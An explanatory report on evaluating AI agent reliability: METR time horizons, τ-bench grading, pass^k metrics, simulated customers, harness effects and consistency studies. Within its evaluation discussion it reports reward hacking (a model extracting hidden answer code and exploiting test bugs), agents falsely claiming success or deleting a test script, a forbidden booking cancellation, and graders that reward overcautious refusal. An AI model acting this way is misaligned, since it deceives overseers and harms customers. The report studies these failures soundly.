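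Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not become less accurate after earlier errors. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not prevent the decline, and telling it to check its answers helped only partly. The training may have made thinking models favor a correct result over a likely continuation. Thinking models also start each turn without their earlier reasoning in view, and their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may have limited the effect of past errors. Removing earlier turns from the history helped ordinary models too, which gives this second explanation some support.

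Thinking also increased how much a model could do in a single turn, measured by the longest list of words it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six words without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If accuracy per step is constant, these last three models were about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99% accurate at each step, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step let GPT-5 handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

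These models are from 2025, and leading models now generally reason before they answer, so self-conditioning may affect them less. But mistakes are unusually easy to recover from in the running sum, because all the words are still in the conversation and a model can add them up again, ignoring its earlier totals. By contrast, a refund agent that promised a customer the wrong amount three messages ago has to deal with that promise. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of agents, including one on online shopping, which suggests that it isn't limited to sums.

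### From steps to human time

Real work seldom divides into equal steps that anyone can count. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. They run an agent about six times on each task. Then they fit a curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

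success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve crosses 80%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, however far it has got. This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then halves with each additional 50% horizon, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon will be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322,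 of the 50% horizon.

Ord took a constant failure rate as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow. Under the repair formula, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors at every step cuts its failure rate to a tenth, but the rate stays constant.

Published pairs of horizons allow a direct test of the 0.322 figure. Ord gives the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the pair for GPT-5. The others are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file.

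| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 | 1.6 h |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 | 1.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.10 | 3.9 h |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 0.23 | 2.1 h |
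| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 0.16 | 1.8 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 0.18 | 5.6 h |

Every ratio is below 0.322, and most are not much more than half that. So a buyer who used the constant-rate model to calculate an 80% horizon from the published 50% horizon would usually get a figure that is too long. The eight results are not independent, because the models attempted largely the same tasks.

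The choice of curve may explain part of the shortfall. METR's curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one, according to its March note (METR, 2026). For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. GPT-5's ratio would have to rise about 1.8 times to go from 0.18 to 0.32, and the two changes combined could be that large. So the published pairs alone can't rule out a constant rate.

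The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon has not risen as models have improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon in the table grew almost eighteenfold and the 80% horizon about twelvefold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the two horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days. More capable models are still more dependable at any given task length. On METR's curve, GPT-5 succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 25 minutes, and Mythos Preview at about 95%. But the longest tasks a model can do half the time are still much longer than the longest it can do 80% of the time.

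### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number than Ord's. That number, the shape, is 1 if the failure rate stays constant during a task, below 1 if it falls, and above 1 if it rises. The shape was below 1 for every AI model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped his assumption of a constant rate. He put the shape at about 0.6 for most AI models, with little change over the years, and about 0.37 for the human testers. A shape of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is much closer to the values in the table.

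An apparent fall in the failure rate doesn't show that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it has got through the early part of a job, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate with a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a constant rate with a half-life of ten hours. Over the whole set, the 50% horizon is 156 minutes and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. The failure rate seems to fall with length only because the long tasks an agent completes are mostly the easy kind.

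Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and METR found that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs of a task would have all given the same result only about 3% of the time.

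Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising failure rates, and more data for the curve can't show which. Running the same task repeatedly can help to distinguish them. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as a single run of an equally demanding two-hour task. The curve for succeeding on both runs should therefore be the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of task length. A falling rate would shift it by more than one doubling, and a rising rate by less.

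Zhao applied this to METR's public records and found no evidence of a falling rate, since no model's 95% interval was entirely above one doubling. In the older of two data releases, the intervals for all five frontier models were below one doubling, which points to a rising rate. The newer release is less clear. The interval was below one doubling for three of the five frontier models that Zhao could test on runs from separate batches, but for none of ten models when he used only tasks with measured human times.

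Even the older result can be read in two ways. Agents may fail more often as a job goes on, as they would if errors led to more errors, or a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time it takes a person. Running the same task at several lengths can show which is happening. Sinha and colleagues did this with the running sum and found that the error rate did rise, but they tested only a very simple kind of task.

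### What the horizons leave uncertain

METR's time horizon estimates for the strongest models are rough because only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and calls the task set nearly saturated. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the Mythos Preview figure in the table is above that limit.

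METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

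Human times are another weak point. The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. METR also averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it is reasonable to trust the pace of progress more than the horizon of any one model.

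Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI models barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

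A horizon also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if these runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

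Most of the tasks used to measure these horizons are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Horizons that forecasters extrapolate from other test scores may be even less accurate. Naam (2026) argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google.

Comparing agents at a fixed success rate can also mislead, because which one looks better can depend on whether that rate is 50%, 80% or 20%. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so GPT-5's 50% horizon is longer than theirs. But Ord notes that people still completed more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, whereas at a constant failure rate they would have completed only 0.4%.

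For a shop that wants to issue refunds without a human check, even an 80% success rate is far too low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Curves that fit the existing data about equally well give very different 99% horizons. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's type of curve gives. For GPT-5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 implies about seven seconds.

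## How do evaluations measure success across a whole workflow?

Any workflow score depends on what the tester counts as success, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Someone testing a refund agent has to choose whether to check the database, the conversation or the agent's own report, and how many times to run each case.

### One task from start to finish

τ-bench has an airline as well as a shop, and its successor, τ²-bench, kept both. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, according to *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The agent has six tools that look things up and six that change records. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to models at many hosting providers, runs the airline tasks regularly and describes some of the runs in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026).

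In task 17, a customer wants to add three checked bags to reservation FQ8APE, change the passenger to Omar Rossi, and upgrade from basic economy to economy, paying with a gift card. These requests are in the simulated customer's hidden instructions, so the agent sees only the airline's written policy, its own tools and what the customer types.

The policy determines which requests the agent may grant. It lets a customer swap one passenger for another, but not change the number of passengers. In OpenRouter's example, GPT-5.1 looked up the customer, found the right reservation among several, and confirmed the changes and the payment method. It then updated the database with three tool calls, one each for the passenger, the cabin and the bags. The simulated customer ended the conversation.

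To grade the run, the checking software carries out the task's reference tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. This check gives 1 if the two databases are identical and 0 otherwise. A second check gives 1 if every required piece of text appears in the agent's messages and 0 otherwise. The score is the product of the two results, except that a run that reaches 200 steps always gets 0. Task 17 has no required text, so GPT-5.1 passed on the database check alone.

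In Task 18, a customer wants five business-class reservations downgraded to economy and asks how much that saves in total. The correct answer is $23,553. GPT-4o-mini made all five downgrades correctly but scored 0 because it added up only some of the fares and told the customer $14,965.

### What τ²-bench changed

In the shop and the airline, only the agent can use tools. Barres and colleagues added a phone company whose customers have to do part of the work. If a customer's mobile data stops working, the agent can turn on roaming from its side, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode. The simulated customer gets 30 tools for operating a simulated phone, and the agent has to explain what to do with them.

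A program builds these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, one or more that fix it, and a check that the phone works again. The program combined faults to produce 2,285 tasks, and confirmed that applying all the reference fixes solved each task and that applying only some of them did not. The researchers tested models on 114 of these tasks.

They also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of both sets of tools. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Both models are from 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an agent that can fix a fault can also talk someone else through fixing it.

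GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline results on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%. In the October results, Claude Fable 5 led with 80.2%, GPT-5.1 scored 77.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, which can finish tasks that take a person about a week, scored 68.0%. Even weak models score well on this test, which is why OpenRouter uses it to compare hosting providers, and 52 of the 148 October entries were within about six points of the top. Astra's lower score therefore doesn't show that it is the weaker model.

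Scores are further from the maximum on a newer set of tasks. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released *τ³-Bench*, which includes tasks set at a bank with 698 internal documents. The agent has to find the relevant rules in these documents, and some of its tools are mentioned only there. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and the success rate rose only to 40% when the testers gave it the right documents. Later in the year, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%.

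### Running the same task again

In one task, an airline customer asks the agent to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. GPT-4o-mini refused in one of OpenRouter's runs, but in another it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund. A single run would record only one of these outcomes, so its pass or fail wouldn't describe the model very well.

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. To estimate the chance that k runs would all succeed, imagine drawing k of the n runs at random. There are C(n,k) ways to do this, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a (zero if b is larger than a). In C(c,k) of them, every run is a success. So

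pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k).

In the same way, C(n−c,k) of the draws contain only failures, and the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 53.6%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96.4%.

Squaring the observed success rate is simpler, but the result is too high on average. If an agent solves a task half the time, two runs will both succeed 25% of the time. A tester who runs the task twice will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The squares of those observed rates average 37.5%, while the formula above averages exactly 25%.

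The tester works out these numbers for each task and only then averages over tasks. Two agents can have the same pass@1 and still come out very differently:

| | pass@1 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |

These agents are the two extremes. If runs are independent, any agent with a pass@1 of 80% has a pass^5 between 32.8% and 80% and a pass@5 between 80% and 99.97%.

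The right measure depends on whether failures can be discarded. A programmer who can test five versions of a piece of code and keep one that works cares about pass@5 and would prefer the second agent. At the refund desk, five customers with the same request all need the right answer, so pass^5 is the relevant measure.

The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reports that on Sierra's leaderboard in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best pass^1 (the same as pass@1) at 70%, while Qwen3.5 was third with about 68%. On pass^4, Qwen3.5 came first with 56%. If it had had a 68% chance on every task, its pass^4 would have been only 21%, so it must have solved many tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. CAR-bench, a 2026 contest for agents, ranks its entrants by pass^3. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent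 takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.

Running the same tasks more times can't make up for having too few tasks. If an agent scores 80% on 50 tasks, the estimate of how it would do on other tasks of the same kind has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the October gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Running each task a hundred times would measure the agent's performance on those 50 very precisely, but the margin for new tasks would still be substantial because the agent may be unusually good or bad at the particular tasks chosen.

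### Ways to grade a run

The mark for the GPT-4o-mini run with the five downgrades depends on what the grader checks. A grader who checks only the final answer would fail it because the sum is wrong, while one who checks only the database would pass it. A grader who gives one mark per downgrade and one for the sum would award five out of six.

Checking a final answer is easy, but the result can depend on formatting. OpenRouter points out that an agent that reports a saving of "$23,552.50" fails because the software searches for "23553". The method also accepts a correct figure from an agent that never accessed the database.

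An end-state check fixes that problem and accepts any route to the correct result. It works poorly on tasks where the agent should do nothing. For the forbidden cancellation, the software verifies only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that refused every request, or immediately transferred every customer to a human, would pass. Tasks like this raise the scores of overly cautious agents, and a shop that chose its refund agent by such a score could end up with one that never issues refunds.

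Requiring an identical database is also very strict, since a single different entry counts as failure. For the phone company, Barres and colleagues instead check conditions, such as whether the customer's phone has service, so any repair that works will pass. But these checks cover only the conditions their author thought of, so an agent could pass by restoring service while leaving the customer on a more expensive plan.

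Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement in a list called a rubric. An agent that has an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement will pass a task with ten requirements only 59.9% of the time. A test author can therefore lower every score by splitting the requirements more finely or adding a few more. Partial credit avoids this and shows developers which requirements the agent missed, but it can be far too generous. For example, an agent that refunds the right item in the right amount, but to a stranger's card, would get most of the credit despite sending the money to the wrong person.

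Some graders check the path the agent took. τ²-bench can optionally require every reference tool call to appear in the run, which can catch a skipped identity check that an end-state check would miss. Other path measures count steps. Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that in one analysis of OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, the best agent scored 42.5% by the usual grading and 17.4% under a measure that also penalised extra actions. Leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the shortest human route. But a stricter path score isn't automatically a better measure of robustness, because it can penalise an agent that opens the wrong order, notices and goes back, even though a shop would want it to correct the mistake.

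The last option is to have a language model read the conversation and judge it. A judge can assess things that a database doesn't record, like whether the agent explained a refusal properly. Each airline task comes with written criteria for the judge, but OpenRouter doesn't use them. The judge may also be wrong. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave eight models 400 short records of agents' actions and asked what, if anything, had gone wrong. When they removed the list of possible answers from the prompt, every model's accuracy fell by 14 to 40 points, to between 54% and 62%. Some of that fall may be due to the simple text-matching rule that converted the free-form answers back into categories. Another limitation is that a language model wrote the records. Still, anyone who uses a judge would be wise to compare it with human graders on a sample first, and to keep its prompt fixed afterwards.

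### What the agent says it did

All of these methods grade the work. They don't directly measure whether the agent can tell good work from bad, which is what the manager of an unsupervised refund desk relies on when the agent closes a case. To measure that, a tester can go back to the confusion matrix. The rows now show whether the agent really did the job, according to the end-state check, and the columns show what it reported. With invented numbers for 1,000 refund cases:

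| | Agent reports "done" | Agent reports a problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really done | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Not done, or done wrongly | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent's success rate is 80%. The precision of its "done" reports is 780 / 900, or 86.7%. Its false-positive rate is 120 / 200, so it reports success in 60% of the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a second agent also succeeds in 800 cases but reports "done" in only 20 of its 200 failures. Its precision is 780 / 800, or 97.5%. An end-state check gives both agents 80%, but the first leaves the shop with 120 unnoticed failures and the second leaves 20.

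The false reports in the top-right and bottom-left cells do different amounts of harm. When the agent reports a problem that doesn't exist, a staff member wastes a few minutes, but when it wrongly reports success, the shop finds out only if a customer complains.

The second kind occurs in real runs. In one airline task, Llama 3.1 8B tried to remove a passenger from a booking, repeatedly got the same error from the tool, and then quoted the customer a $200 refund it had made up. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes coding agents that submitted their work while the tests were visibly failing, including one that deleted the test script first.

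These are weaker or older models, and individual cases don't show how often this happens. Some broader evidence suggests that agents are poor judges of their own runs. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* rates 13 agents on whether their confidence is higher when they succeed than when they fail, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The agents score between 0.42 and 0.75, and five are below 0.5. With only 26 tasks, some of the differences between agents will be luck.

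### Faulty tasks

Princeton uses only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 are defective. According to Princeton's page on the tasks, some have the wrong answer key or an ambiguous description. In others, the key contradicts the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy says it can't cancel. Some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, so no agent could do what the customer asks.

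In Princeton's results for Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 good ones, which implies that it passed roughly a third of the 24 faulty tasks. Some of the faulty tasks may still be solvable, but where the answer key contradicts the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

Faults like these are common in agent tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, the instructions asked for a query in one database language and the tests were written for another (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points among 19 agents but barely changed their order (rank correlation 0.958). So faulty tasks may do less harm to comparisons between models than to estimates of how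 often an agent succeeds, which a shop needs when deciding whether to remove the human check.

Sierra has since corrected many of the τ-bench tasks, using audits by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and others. Comparing a 2024 score with a 2026 score is therefore risky, even if both are labeled "τ-bench airline".

### Simulated customers

The model that plays the customer makes mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of a sample of conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer:

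| | Conversations | With any error by the customer | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone company | 50 | 16% | 6% |

At these rates, a perfect agent would score about 87% on the airline tasks. The phone company's simulated customers made fewer errors, which the researchers attribute to the customers' tools. A simulated customer that has to check a simulated phone can't easily invent what the screen shows.

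In OpenRouter's τ²-bench runs, a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the customer. It sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished, reveals its hidden instructions, or keeps a stuck agent going until the 200-step limit. Changing the model that plays the customer changes the scores, which is one reason τ²-bench results from different papers rarely agree.

The reviewers mostly checked whether the simulated customer followed its instructions. A customer that follows them perfectly can still be unlike the people who contact a real shop, who may be impatient, leave out the order number or bring up another order halfway through. Barres and colleagues described the customer in some phone tasks as a retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, and in others as an office administrator who is comfortable with phones. Agents tended to do worse with the librarian. They did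 about as badly, or worse, when the customer had no description.

Sierra's tests of voice agents are further evidence that easy customers raise scores. Across three companies' voice agents, success rates were 31% to 51% when the simulated caller spoke clearly and never interrupted. They fell to between 26% and 38% with accents, background noise, a poor line and interruptions. A text-based refund desk would avoid the noise but would still face typos, half-finished messages and customers who change their minds. Replaying a few hundred real conversations and comparing the agent's success rate with its score on the simulated ones could show how much these matter.

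### Does the score describe the model or the whole system?

The harness can matter more than any of this, most clearly in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then finish the levels. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model takes forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, which means replacing the earlier part with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

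| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%. That score and the 62.7% people usually contrast it with come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The adapter was also cheaper, at $18,817 instead of $40,705 for the "high" run.

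OpenAI had already explained much of the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which is about the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation. They also suggest that lost reasoning isn't the only cause, since the gap is 61 points even with reasoning effort set to "none".

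Changing either the model or the harness can move the score by tens of points, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. In the same official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so those differences can't come from the harness. Even with the better settings, Sol didn't get close to 99.9%.

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness by saying that it compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and that a truly general model should be able to cope with them. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that people use them that way. Both positions are reasonable. Scores from the Standard harness are better for studying whether models are becoming more capable, while scores from runs that keep earlier reasoning in view are closer to what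 a shop buying a refund agent needs, provided the shop will run the model with the same settings. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

Some evidence for harness effects is weaker. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite a range of more than 50 points among submissions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, on a programming test. The lowest-scoring submission used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the highest-scoring used Claude Opus 4.6, so most of the range may have nothing to do with the harness. Their OSWorld example is better evidence because the model stayed the same. An agent built on GPT-5 went from 65.6% to 69.9% when its harness made ten attempts and chose the best.

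The company that hosts a model can affect how often its tool calls fail. In October, OpenRouter reported that its system for sending requests to more dependable providers had cut the tool-call error rate from 3.9% to 1.7% for the models that used it. A business that tests a model at one provider and then switches to a cheaper provider should rerun its tests.

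## Are more capable models more consistent from one run to the next?

More capable models usually complete more tasks on every attempt. But they don't always repeat their results more often, because a weak model can fail every time, and some measures count that as perfect consistency. This is one reason studies published in 2026 seem to disagree.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants. GAIA's questions have short answers, but finding them can require searching the web, reading a spreadsheet or running code.

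Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then made three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways to imitate how people type, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. One version of a question about Paris asks for the "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower".
- Software interfered with 20% of tool calls, for instance by simulating a timeout.
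- Tools and data changed format, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

After each task, the agent also rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. These are the main measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that succeed |
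| Trajectory consistency | How similar the runs are in the actions the agent takes and in their order |
| Resource consistency | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy after a change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Discrimination | How often a successful run gets a higher confidence rating than a failed one |

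The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and a measure that combines calibration with discrimination. Safety has a separate score because an average could hide rare but serious failures.

Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's fixed tools leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

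Recent models' confidence in their work was more realistic overall, although on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. The newest models also broke the airline's rules less often, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

### Faults and rewording

Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with faults, but the test was easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. According to the published code, the software that causes a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of seeing any error. The result is encouraging for occasional faults, but it doesn't show how well models would handle a longer outage, such as a shop's order system being down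 for an hour.

Changing formats also did little harm. Rabanser and colleagues point out that they tested only a small part of the changes real systems go through, such as a database moving to a new structure.

Rewording the instructions hurt accuracy more, and the effect varied widely between models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an agent that misreads an airline request still takes one of a few possible actions, while on the web it can start an entirely different search. The rewordings mix typos with new phrasing, so the scores don't show which of the two lowered accuracy. The latest models did somewhat better than earlier ones.

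### Are small models really more consistent?

Surprisingly, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The formula for outcome consistency could also explain the finding.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, the scores are:

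| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Chance that five runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 3.1% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59.0% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

An agent that improved from 10% to 60% would lose nearly all of its consistency score and would have to reach 90% to get it back. Rabanser and colleagues say the measure separates consistency from capability, but it divides by 0.25 whatever the agent's accuracy. There is a sign of this problem in their own results, where some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. The researchers think this is probably because the models failed those questions every time.

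The settings may also have favoured some of the smaller models. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero wherever they could. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at the provider's default. As a result, several of the small models ran without a major source of variation that some of the strongest models still had.

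With five runs per task, the score is also too high on average. A task that the agent solves half the time should score 0 but averages 0.2, and the same error shrinks every difference between models by a fifth.

So the finding may be correct about repeated outcomes, but it isn't a reason to choose a small model for the refund desk.

Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a page on the study's website, still lists the same conclusions, including the one about small models. These conclusions have changed little since the first version of the study, which covered 14 models and found "modest" gains, according to the announcement *New Paper*. The newest models in the results are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May 2026. The university has paused adding new models to *HAL*, its main agent leaderboard, so evidence on models from late 2026 has to come from elsewhere.

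### Would enough capability make the question go away?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they expect agents to remain far from perfect because researchers keep writing harder tests. They add that an accurate agent may still do much worse after a small change in its input.

The point about harder tests matters more to researchers than to a shop. A harder benchmark doesn't make refund cases harder, so a model could become nearly perfect at refunds while staying erratic at scientific research. The argument that agents with equal accuracy can fail in different patterns is more useful to a shop, and ShellBench's results make it possible to check.

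### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on everyday chores such as planning a trip or checking a bill. They grouped more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants into common types, and developers built 100 tasks from those types. In each task, the agent gets a short request and a folder of emails, receipts, calendars and other files, some of them out of date. A language model graded 90 of the tasks, where the median folder held 188 files, and code tests graded the other ten.

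The researchers ran the models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, which left 59 combinations of model and harness and 53,100 runs. These are the averages over all combinations, and the results for the best model:

| | Average | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| pass@3 | 61.2% | 75.1% |
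| pass^3 | 28.2% | 48.8% |

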